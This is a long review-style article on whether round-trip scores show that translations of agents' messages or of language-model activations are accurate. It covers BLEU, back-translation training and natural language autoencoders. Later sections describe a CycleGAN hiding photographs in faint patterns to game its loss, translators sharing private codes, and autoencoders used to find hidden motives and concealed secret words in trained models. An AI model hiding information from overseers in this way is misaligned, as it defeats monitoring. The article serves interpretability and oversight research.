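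Wholesale copying can't explain Levy and colleagues' results, because their translations had BLEU scores between 6 and 9. English that consisted almost entirely of copied symbols would share hardly any words with human captions and would score close to zero, as did the systems that copied over 80% of their output. Occasional copying is harder to rule out. In one of the caption experiments, an English-to-German system copied 42% of its tokens but had a BLEU score of 15.8. The English examples that Levy and colleagues discuss look like ordinary captions, but they come from the better translations, and the paper's list of translation measures doesn't include a copying rate.

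A check for copying would be easy to add. Liu and colleagues use a copying ratio, which is the number of copied tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the output. Between English and German, a researcher has to decide which copies are legitimate names, but an agents' protocol has no names in common with English. Any symbol in F's output is therefore a mistake, provided the researcher gives the symbols labels that don't appear in ordinary English. A label such as "35" would be a bad choice because a caption might mention a number 35 bus.

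She could also forbid F from using the symbols. Kim and colleagues list restricting the output vocabulary as one remedy for copying, but warn that such remedies may harm training in other ways. The ban would be simple to apply to an agents' protocol because the two vocabularies needn't overlap.

### One English word for every symbol

Even if F can't use the symbols in its English output, it can still replace each one with a fixed English word. If it always writes "tennis" for symbol 35 and "giraffe" for symbol 40, G can recover both symbols, whatever they mean. The copying ratio would be zero because the English would contain no copied symbols.

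A word-for-word dictionary can be a perfect translation, as it would be for the toy protocol, where A means red and X means circle. Whether one can exist for a real protocol depends on how the agents use their symbols. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) introduced a way to measure this. The researchers trained agents to identify objects that fit a description, such as all the red triangles, then counted how often each symbol appeared when the description included each concept ("red", "triangle"). An algorithm searched for the dictionary with the highest total count, using each symbol and each concept at most once. The total, divided by the number of symbols or concepts in each example (whichever was larger), gives a score between 0 and 1.

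Across two games and several settings, the best dictionaries scored between 0.23 and 0.73. The highest score came from a game in which each description used one of 50 concepts. When descriptions in the same game used up to four concepts, the score fell to 0.23, although the agents still reached 77% accuracy. The main problem was ambiguity. In 69% of cases in that setting, the agents used the same symbol for different concepts.

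The low score means that even the best one-word-per-symbol dictionary would be mostly wrong about those agents. But such a dictionary could still get a perfect round-trip score if F gave each of the agents' 64 symbols a different English word. The game has only 50 concepts, so at least 14 of those words would have to come from outside it.

Levy and colleagues' agents also had 64 symbols and used the same type of channel, but they described photographs rather than objects with a fixed list of attributes, so the 0.23 may not apply to them. Their translator writes whole captions and learned from human ones, so it should be unlikely to produce a bare list of words. But F could still hide a dictionary in fluent sentences by describing a plausible scene each time and using the choice of animal, colour or piece of furniture to identify the symbols.

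## When round-trip scores do track translation quality

The false passes that Somers found came from early translation systems and from scores that count matching words. When later researchers changed both the systems and the scoring, round-trip scores often agreed well with other measures of translation quality. Whether those results apply to a translator of agents' messages depends on the conditions that produced them.

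### Comparing meanings instead of words

Word-overlap metrics penalise a sentence that comes back reworded. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of "it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "it will not change student behavior immediately". Its BLEU score was 15 out of 100, near the bottom of 1,997 sentences.

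Moon and colleagues replaced BLEU with scores that compare meanings. One of these, BERTScore, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, so "instantly" can match "immediately".

They tried this on systems from a 2019 translation competition, whose output people had already rated. Google Translate did all the return translations. The table shows each score's correlation with the systems' average human ratings, where 1 is perfect. Only the score in the last column needs a human reference translation.

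| Direction | BLEU, round trip | BERTScore, round trip | BLEU, against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| English to Czech | −0.63 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| English to Chinese | −0.60 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Average of eight directions out of English | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Average of seven directions into English | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Comparing meanings helped in every row. For English to German, the round trip did slightly better than BLEU with a reference, but for English to Chinese it was still nearly useless. All the competing systems were neural, so the old rule of passing unknown words through unchanged can't explain the negative correlations. Rewording is a more likely cause, because a system that translates freely recovers the exact original words less often.

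The results are much weaker for single sentences. For two German translations of the same English sentence, the round-trip BERTScore matched the human raters' preference about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The published figure is a Kendall correlation of 0.19.) BLEU with a reference matched it only about 62% of the time. Averaging over many sentences removes much of this noise when the aim is to rate a whole system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one message means. The correlations also tended to fall towards zero or below when Moon and colleagues compared only the best few systems, so the high figures partly reflect how easy it is to tell good systems from bad ones.

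The choice of back-translator mattered fairly little as long as it was reasonably good. The correlation for BERTScore was 0.79 with a German-to-English model saved early in its training, and 0.94 after the same model had trained four times as long. Three online services gave between 0.95 and 0.96. But two back-translators of nearly equal quality gave different correlations. Moon and colleagues suspect that some models correct errors when translating back, for instance when "Kim Jong Un" becomes "Kim" in German and returns as "Kim Jong Un".

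No competitor had trained its system together with Google's, so the two were unlikely to share a private code. If one system had mistranslated "red" as "blue", the other would have translated it back as "blue".

### Predicting forward scores across languages

Zhuo and colleagues, whose experiments switched copying on and off, went on to ask whether round-trip scores can stand in for forward scores that nobody has measured. They used 33 languages, which gives 1,056 directions, and fitted a straight-line formula:

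predicted forward score from A to B = w₁ × (round-trip score starting in A) + w₂ × (round-trip score starting in B) + b.

Zhuo and colleagues fitted w₁, w₂ and b using translations by one neural system, mBART50, in directions with human reference translations, where the true forward score was known. They then applied the formula to other systems and to languages left out of the fitting.

| System | Languages | Average error, in BLEU points | Correlation with true forward score |
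|---|---|---|---|
| mBART50 | used in fitting | 1.80 | 0.94 |
| M2M-100 | used in fitting | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| Google Translate | used in fitting | 4.09 | 0.93 |
| mBART50 | new | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| M2M-100 | new | 2.99 | 0.94 |

This is the best evidence that a round trip can predict forward quality without a reference for the language in question. It covers many languages, and the formula also worked on systems it was not fitted on, though with about twice the error. In a smaller breakdown by amount of training text, the correlation was less consistent. It fell to 0.51 for M2M-100 translating between languages with plenty of text, and was 0.22 for mBART50 translating from languages with a moderate amount into languages with little.

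The correlations in the table are computed across language pairs, and a pair that is hard to translate in one direction is often hard in the other. Part of the correlation may therefore arise only because some languages are harder for every system. A researcher with a single emergent protocol faces a different problem, which is choosing between two translators of the same language.

Zhuo and colleagues also report that adding round-trip scores improved a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. The round-trip score is one input among several in that model, and training on human ratings determines how much weight it gets.

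### Round trips as benchmarks for current language models

Large language models have made the method popular again, because one model can translate in both directions and another can judge whether two English passages mean the same thing. Skorobogat and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 200 English texts, including abstracts, slang and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. A model translates each text through a chain of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. The benchmark has eight such chains. The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80.

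The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on chains of languages with abundant training text, but only 59% on the two chains that included languages such as Quechua and Amharic. The next best model passed 32% on those two. The benchmark clearly separates models, and the scores follow the pattern one would expect from a measure of translation ability.

Skorobogat and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. They used simpler round trips, through one language at a time, and compared six configurations: three models, each with and without extended reasoning. With six items, 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. This is encouraging, and a rival benchmark of translated mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.09 for the same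 six configurations. But six is a very small sample, and the voters were rating answers in general, not translations. Skorobogat and colleagues treat the figure as a sign of direction, not as a test that stands alone.

They also wrote 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar to provoke the classic failures. Models ranked similarly on these and on the main benchmark (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the type of text). However, they scored the difficult sentences by round trip too, so the agreement can't reveal a fault that every round trip misses. Their inspection of individual cases is more useful. When the intermediate translation was clumsy, stronger models often carried the clumsiness into the final English because their instructions were to translate faithfully. If that is typical, such models repair fewer errors than Brislin feared.

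*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used 100 English sentences and 29 other languages. The model under test translates a sentence, then translates the result back in a separate request without seeing the original. Three small language models compare the two English versions and score them from 1 to 5. One of the most common faults found concerned who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" would come back as "the concerns were dismissed".

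Average scores for the 29 languages had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of a large web archive. On a scale from 0 to 1, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Since models are trained on far more German than Fijian, this again suggests that the scores reflect real ability.

Burkert and colleagues tested their judges against three professional linguists on 300 round trips. The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' average scores at 0.78, slightly higher than the typical correlation between two linguists (0.71). The judges were therefore about as good as people at this comparison. But both the judges and the linguists saw only the English at each end, so they could not have noticed a wrong translation in the middle if the final English was still right.

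Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel, and that the method can't show which direction introduced a fault. In reply to the first point, they cite Aiken and Park's study and the benchmark's agreement with LMArena. Neither resolves the problem, because nobody rated the forward translations in Aiken and Park's study, and LMArena's users never saw the translations that the benchmark tested. The older studies by Moon and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues are still better evidence on whether the forward translation is right, because they compared round trips with separate measurements of it.

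### Translation into logic, where a computer can check the answer

Translations into logic can often be judged without human raters, because a program can often prove whether two formulas mean the same thing. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) took correct translations of English sentences into logic and made copies with one deliberate error, such as a reversed "if–then" or a missing "not". They measured how well several checks distinguished the correct formulas from the altered ones.

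One check translated the formula into English and back into a formula. Another translated the formula into English, then asked a language model whether each clause of the original sentence appeared in the translation, and vice versa. A third, included for comparison, only asked a language model whether the formula matched the sentence. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Guessing would score 50%. The first two columns show results for established collections of short reasoning problems, and the third for a new set of longer sentences.

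| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English to formula | 56.2% | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| Clause comparison after returning to English | 69.7% | 97.6% | 63.8% |
| Asking a language model directly | 89.0% | 96.5% | 74.4% |

The first check probably did poorly because it starts from the formula under suspicion and never goes back to the original sentence. Suppose the sentence is "every cat is an animal" and the faulty formula means "every animal is a cat". If a good translator describes the faulty formula correctly and another recovers it from that description, the check passes. A test of F would repeat this mistake if it sent F's English through G and F again and compared only the two English texts, so it has to start from the agent's message and return to it.

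The clause comparison starts from the original sentence. It did very well on one collection but was mediocre on the other two, although the kinds of error were similar. All these checks used small language models with at most about seven billion parameters, so current frontier models might do better. But good results on simple sentences poorly predicted results on longer ones, and the round trip did worse than the direct question on two of the three collections.

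Clark and Katz got much better results from their own method, which uses a hand-built English grammar to work out what a sentence can mean and a solver to compare those readings with the formula. It was right about every pair in the table's three collections. It can also return no verdict, as it did for about 22% of the correct reference formulas in ProofWriter. Its advantage is that it works out the meaning without using the translator, but nobody has such a grammar for an emergent protocol.

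### One text, sixteen readers

A round trip from a formal expression to English and back is closer to what a researcher would do with agents' messages. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, asked language models to turn arithmetic expressions with two to eight operations into short word problems. A second model had to recover the expression from the word problem alone. A program then checked whether the two expressions were mathematically equivalent, so B + A counted as a correct return of A + B.

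Each of the 16 models read the word problems written by every model, including its own. Scores for the same texts varied widely between readers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word problems, readers recovered between 1.6% and 88.9% of the expressions.

| Writer | Reader | Expressions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | 88.5% |
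| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% |

The last two rows use the same two models with their roles swapped, and the scores differ by 60.4 percentage points. Gemma was fairly good at reading but very poor at writing. A single round-trip score therefore measures the two models together, and it is weak evidence of F's quality unless one knows how good G is.

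Having many readers makes it possible to separate the writer's errors from the readers' errors. If at least one of the 16 readers recovered the expression, Suau and colleagues counted the word problem as faithful and attributed the failures to the readers that got it wrong. If none did, they attributed the failures to the writer. By this rule, at least 73.6% of the failures came from the writer. They also compared the readers' answers when all of them were wrong. If most returned the same wrong expression, the word problem was probably clear but described something else. If they all returned different ones, it was probably garbled or ambiguous.

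They measured the readers' limits separately by giving them the expressions in a lossless computer notation. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen3 model recovered 85% to 88% of these, compared with 51% to 70% from the strongest writers' word problems. Without this baseline, one might have blamed the English for errors the reader would have made anyway.

Any word problem that contained mathematical notation was rejected by a filter and counted as a failure, so a writer could not succeed by copying the expression into its text. All of the four frontier models' word problems passed the filter, but only 20% of the smallest model's did.

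High round-trip scores between models from different companies are good evidence that the English means what it appears to mean. The models learned English from human writing and were not trained together on this task, so they had little opportunity to develop a shared private code.

### Which conditions an emergent protocol can meet

Round-trip scores were most informative when four conditions held:

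1. Both translators had learned from text that people wrote, with enough evidence to connect the two languages.
2. The forward translator copied little.
3. The comparison at the end responded to meaning, not wording.
4. Someone had checked the scores against translations of known quality.

A translator of agents' messages can meet the second condition easily, because a filter can reject any English translation that contains the agents' symbols. The filter would still accept a translation that replaces each symbol with a fixed English word.

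The third condition can also be met. The agents' own listener can judge a message round trip, and language models can judge an English one. The validation by Burkert and colleagues is relevant to the English round trip because their judges also compared English with English. Plain descriptions of photographs should be easier to compare than irony or idioms.

The analogy with human languages fails on the first condition. Moon and colleagues trained their own German-to-English models on 37 million sentence pairs, while an emergent protocol has only messages matched with captions of the same photographs, which are not true pairs.

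Training G separately from F, on different photographs, would still help, because G could not adapt to how F translates. Several back-translators trained this way could also be used together to check F's translations. But none of them would expose a mistake that every translator had learned from the captions, such as translating a message that means "pale background" as "giraffe".

For the fourth condition, a researcher needs translations whose quality she already knows, and a real emergent protocol comes with none. She could design protocols with known meanings, train the same kind of translator on them, and measure how round-trip scores relate to forward scores, as Zhuo and colleagues did for human languages. Their formula worked on languages that were not used to fit it, but people use those languages to talk about much the same things. A designed protocol with one symbol for colour and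 one for shape may be a poor guide to an emergent protocol whose symbols depend on the brightness of a few pixels in a photograph.

When Zhuo and colleagues applied their formula to a system it was not fitted on, the predictions were typically off by three or four BLEU points. In Levy and colleagues' four games, the translations of agents' messages scored between 6.1 and 9.2, so an error of that size would be about as large as the difference between the best and worst scores.

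## Translators trained on the round trip itself

Training a translator on round trips is one way to make it do well on them. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts F and G so that the round trip recovers more of the original message. This can produce a useful translator where no parallel text exists, but it makes a high round-trip score much weaker evidence that the translations are accurate.

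The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how much more often faithful translators pass than false ones. In the earlier example of two translators that go wrong independently, a perfect score was 23 times as likely with a faithful F as with a false one, so it raised the probability that F was faithful from 50% to about 96%. If training instead continues until 99% of faithful translators and 97% of false ones pass, a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 50.5%. It is circular to train a translator until it scores well and then cite the score as evidence that its English is right.

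Testing on new messages doesn't remove the problem, because translators that systematically swap "red" and "blue" will do so in those too. A low score is still a useful warning, because it means the pair has failed at the task it was trained for.

### Learning from two separate piles of text

Levy and colleagues trained their translator partly on round trips, using a method that other researchers had developed for human languages. The method needs no paired texts and has four stages.

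1. Pretraining on English. The program hides some of the words in English sentences, and a network learns to guess them. To fill the gap in "a giraffe eating ___", it has to learn that "leaves" is more likely than "traffic". By the end, it has learned a lot about English and nothing about the messages.
2. Adapting to agent messages. The developer adds the agents' symbols to the network's vocabulary and repeats the guessing exercise on both messages and captions. Because one network handles both, it may come to treat a symbol and a word alike if they occur in similar patterns. No example tells it whether such a match is right.
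3. Denoising. The program damages a text, for instance by dropping words or changing their order, and the network learns to restore it. "Leaves giraffe eating" should become "a giraffe eating leaves", and a damaged message should become the original message.
4. Back-translation training. F translates a real message into English, and G learns to recover the message from that English. G also translates a real caption into a message, and F learns to recover the caption. The program keeps using the latest versions of F and G, so the synthetic half of each pair changes as they learn.

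The last two stages usually run together. If m is a message, e is a caption, and m̃ and ẽ are damaged copies, the two losses are

denoising loss = − average log₂ P(m | m̃) − average log₂ P(e | ẽ),

back-translation loss = − average log₂ P_G(m | F(m)) − average log₂ P_F(e | G(e)).

P_G(m | F(m)) is the probability that G assigns to the original message m, given F's English translation of it. A probability of 90% adds 0.15 bits to the loss, and a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits. Training reduces the loss, which makes the original message more probable.

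The first half of the back-translation loss is closely related to the information bound that Ormazabal and colleagues use. In the toy protocol, with its four equally common messages, F's English carries at least two bits minus this loss. Reducing the loss therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of information in the English, but doesn't show whether an ordinary reader could extract it.

### Which parts reward recovery and which reward English

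| Part of the training | What lowers the loss | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Guessing hidden English words | Everything about the messages |
| Adapting | Guessing hidden words and hidden symbols | Which symbols match which words |
| Denoising | Restoring damaged text in the same language | Which symbols match which words |
| Back-translation, starting from a message | G recovers the message | Whether F's English was true |
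| Back-translation, starting from a caption | F recovers the caption | Whether G chose the right message |

Only the last two rows reward recovery after translation. The first three rows create pressure towards ordinary English, and so does the last, though less obviously.

When the trip starts from a message, the usual procedure treats F's English as fixed and adjusts only G. F gets no direct credit for writing something that G can decode. F learns from the trips that start from a caption, where the text it has to produce is always something a person wrote. It therefore practises writing real captions. (If F and G share a network, adjusting one also changes the other, so the separation isn't complete.)

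During this practice, the captions are real but G wrote the messages F reads, so F can learn G's mistakes. If G translates "red circle" as BX, which actually means a blue circle, F learns to translate BX as "red circle", which is fluent English but wrong. A translator can also learn to copy its input this way. If an English-to-German translator leaves a caption in English, its partner practises turning English into English, and may then copy real German instead of translating it.

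A small initial bias can decide the outcome. Suppose that F starts out giving "blue" a probability of 51% and "red" 49% when it reads the letter A, and the reverse when it reads B. If the program always keeps the most probable translation, F writes "blue" for every A. G trains on these pairs and learns to always translate "blue" as A. F then trains on G's messages until its probability of "blue" for A reaches 100% and the back-translation loss for colour falls to zero. If F had started with a 51% preference for "red" when reading A, the same steps would have led to the correct translation and the same loss.

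In this example, back-translation training makes the translators consistent with each other, but the earlier stages determine which consistent translation they learn. The translation learned by systems of this kind therefore depends heavily on the starting point.

### Photographs hidden inside maps

An early demonstration of how badly joint training can go wrong came from images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) F turned photographs into maps, and G turned maps into photographs. With x for a photograph and y for a map, the round-trip part of the loss was

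‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where the bars measure the difference between two images. Unlike text, an image can be adjusted by tiny amounts, so the error signal can travel from G's output back through the map to F. F therefore did get direct credit for maps that helped G.

When the researchers gave F a photograph it had never seen, G turned the resulting map back into a nearly identical photograph. G even restored details that the map did not show. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed solid grey there, but the dots reappeared in G's version.

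To find out how, Chu and colleagues zoomed in on the map and increased the contrast within each small area. Regions that had looked blank contained a fine pattern, which did not appear in a real map treated the same way. F had encoded the photograph in this pattern, which was too faint to see without the added contrast.

They then disturbed the map and measured how much G's photograph changed:

- Random noise of about three steps on the 256-step brightness scale, which nobody would notice, changed the photograph almost as much as stronger noise did.
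- Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to make files smaller, destroyed the reconstruction.
- Noise that varied smoothly across the map had far less effect.

G was therefore getting most of its information from the fine pattern rather than from the roads and buildings a person would see. Chu and colleagues could also take virtually any map, add a faint pattern, and make G produce an aerial photograph of their choice. This is the image version of a private code, because G recovers a different place from the one the map shows. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals.

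Chu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two kinds of image. Many photographs fit the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, but the loss penalises G for getting those details wrong. A translator of agents' messages has the same mismatch when a trip starts from English. A trip that starts from a message doesn't have it, so F doesn't need to hide information in its English, but the recovery score doesn't prevent F from doing so.

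English has no equivalent of faint pixels, but a writer can still hide information in the choice of words. If a caption has six places where F can choose between two equally good words, those choices can carry six bits, enough to identify any one of 64 symbols, whatever the caption describes. Having someone else rewrite the caption before G reads it would be the closest equivalent to saving the map as a JPEG.

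### Natural language autoencoders

The most ambitious recent systems of this kind are natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They are paired models that turn a language model's activations into English and back.

The design is comparable to a translator of agents' messages. F describes in English something people can't read, G rebuilds the original from the English alone, and nobody has a reference translation. But an activation is not a message between agents, because the same network produces and uses it, and no sender chose it to help a listener win a game. Denamganaï treats the training as a kind of referential game in which the listener has to reconstruct the target instead of picking it from a set of candidates.

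Natural language autoencoders also have two advantages over a translator of agents' messages. F starts as a copy of the model that produced the activation, so it can already write English and has much of that model's knowledge. The model produces the activation while processing a text, so people can check F's description of that text.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The reason it gives is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy with the loss

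average of ‖h − G(F(h))‖²,

where h is the original activation, scaled to a standard length. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus this loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. Guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, so a score of 0.7 means that 30% of the squared error remains.

G learns by ordinary regression, which brings its output closer to the original numbers. F learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for openly available models, F writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Unlike in back-translation training, F's reward depends directly on how well G can reconstruct the activation from F's text, and the reconstruction loss never compares that text with anything a person wrote.

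The round trip alone does not keep the text readable, so the developers used Claude's summaries as a starting point and penalised F for drifting from their style. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by reading snippets of text and describing what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

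The joint training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. But in some early runs without the initial summaries, the reconstruction score went up while F's text became garbled, so the failure couldn't be detected from the score alone.

### What happened when someone rewrote the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in F's text by shuffling its bullet points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before passing it to G. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but both changes discard information, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

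These results differ greatly from those for the maps, where an invisible change was enough to ruin the reconstruction. If F's exact choice of words carried hidden information, a French translation should have destroyed most of it.

In Denamganaï's test on an openly available pair, a typical rewording did little harm, which supports this conclusion with two qualifications. Shuffling all the words in a description did about seven times as much damage as a typical rewording, so G relies partly on word order, as any reader of English would. And one rewording in 20 moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to a different conversation's description. A judge had approved these rewordings as having the same meaning, and reading them does not reveal which ones will cause such large shifts.

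According to Denamganaï, a study by Anurin found that one model's G could still use descriptions written by another model's F, but performance fell by roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the content therefore seems to be in English that both models can use, although part of the improvement is specific to the pair.

None of these tests can show that the descriptions are true. A French translation of a false sentence is still false, and G can recover the same activation from both versions.

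### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that this method is necessary to get it.

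Editing the descriptions gives stronger evidence. Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and F's description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They used G to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to Claude's activation. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and the edit worked as intended about half the time.

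The score alone could not have shown this, because F and G would have reconstructed the activations just as well if both had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse". With the meanings swapped, though, the edit should have pushed the poem the wrong way. Claude was not part of the joint training, so its behaviour is a separate check on how G interprets the words. This check covers only the words that the researchers edited.

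The method has also led to discoveries that people could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, without access to the training data they had used. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model's activations.

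In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model before that training, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Because the researchers knew the secret words, they could check the descriptions without relying on the reconstruction score.

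In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) retrained the system on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. Mossing also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication. They asked Qwen to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a piece of prose was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen guessed better from the descriptions of its activations than from the text. This suggests that the activations contained information Qwen couldn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable model needed the descriptions less.

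### Why training leaves false statements in place

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that F's descriptions also contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. One description of the couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, included a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in F's descriptions at several nearby points in the text.

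The claim-deletion test suggested that true claims help the reconstruction more than false ones. If so, the flat rate is odd. Šekrst and Geld argue that training should have reduced falsehood if the objective penalised it.

Denamganaï's measurements suggest that the pressure towards truth can be weak. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as falsifying one claim did. Training that rewards low error would therefore favour finding wording that works well with G far more than correcting a false detail. The measurement comes from one pair of models and covers only claims about the text.

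Zhang and Turner tested the point more directly in an experiment that Denamganaï summarises. They trained two pairs on activations from the same model and varied only the descriptions that F first learned from, which were ordinary for one pair and implausible for the other. After joint training, the ordinary pair scored 0.70 and the implausible pair 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary pair's claims plausible, but only 0.7% of the implausible pair's.

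So two translators can be almost equally good at the round trip while one makes plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. Joint training did little to narrow this gap, raising plausibility from 0.08% to 0.7% in the implausible pair and lowering it from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary one. Denamganaï notes that the summary depends on the language model's judgement of what is plausible, which nobody validated. But excessive strictness alone would not explain why the two pairs differed so much.

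Chalnev independently developed a similar system. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Anthropic does not claim that every sentence in the descriptions is true. It recommends reading them for themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is good for ordinary behaviour, as in the Russian example, but fails where the tool matters most. If a model has a real hidden objective, there may be no other way to check a description of that objective.

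They make a similar objection to the finding that the descriptions mention being tested more often when Claude really is in a test. Some internal state clearly differs between tests and normal use. But that state could represent the artificial style of the prompts, in which case F's description of it as a belief about being tested would be wrong. We can't tell from the reconstruction score which reading is correct.

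### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions keep improving as more training improves the reconstruction, using 12 training runs of 500 steps each. Every measure of usefulness improved dramatically in the first 100 steps, but after that the measures moved in different directions.

| What the descriptions had to reveal | After the first 100 steps |
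|---|---|
| A secret word the model was hiding | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer | Roughly flat |
| A blogger's age group | Roughly flat |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem | Declined |
| The period in which someone wrote a piece of prose | Declined |

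The reconstruction reward kept rising while the last two measures fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that F had limited room and replaced information useful to a reader with information more useful to G. According to Denamganaï, Anurin also found that reconstruction improved while the descriptions' ability to reveal implanted behaviours declined or fluctuated. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising round-trip score when to stop training.

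Copying reappeared in a new form when Bazzani and Mossing built a version of F that could read the activations at 12 consecutive positions in a text. On average, its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. They then trained a G on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Quotation alone could therefore have earned most of the score, but even a completely accurate quotation only tells the reader what the model had just read. Bazzani and Mossing did not consider this a major problem yet, because the new version did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests.

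They also tried to reward truth directly. During a short final phase of 50 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 compared F's claims with the text and its likely continuations, and F earned extra reward for accurate, specific claims. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little harm to most other measures. When they applied this kind of supervision from the beginning, F avoided mistakes by becoming vague. For a notice about Cornell's Korean language programme, the standard F wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the F supervised throughout wrote only that it was probably a university event involving Korean language or culture.

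This remedy would be harder to apply to agents' messages. Bazzani and Mossing could check F's claims because they had the text that the activation came from. The nearest equivalent for an agent's message is the photograph that the sender saw. But if a judge rewarded F for English that fits the photograph, "a giraffe eating leaves" would earn the full reward even when the message meant only "pale background".

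## Added tests that make false translations fail

A pair of translators can pass every round trip with false English because G may have learned whatever code F uses. One remedy is to give F's English to back-translators that never learned the code. Other remedies are to alter the English before G reads it, or to leave G out and compare the English with the scene the sender saw.

### Averaging over several back-translators

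Zhuo and colleagues tested the first idea on human languages and called it X-Check. Every system translates back the output of all the others as well as its own, so five systems produce 25 sets of round trips. With F_i for the i-th forward translator, G_j for the j-th of M back-translators and x for a source text, each combination gets the score

S(i, j) = f( G_j(F_i(x)), x ),

where f is their formula for predicting a forward score from a round-trip score. The final score of translator i is its average over all the back-translators:

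S(i) = [ S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, M) ] / M.

The researchers ran mock competitions between three to five honest neural systems, then added statistical systems that copied unknown words. The table shows the Pearson correlation between predicted and true forward scores. The rows with copying systems cover only four language directions, so it is safer to compare across a row than down a column.

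| Honest systems | Copying systems | Each system translates its own output back | X-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.98 |
| 4 | none | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.33 | 0.98 |
| 5 | none | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

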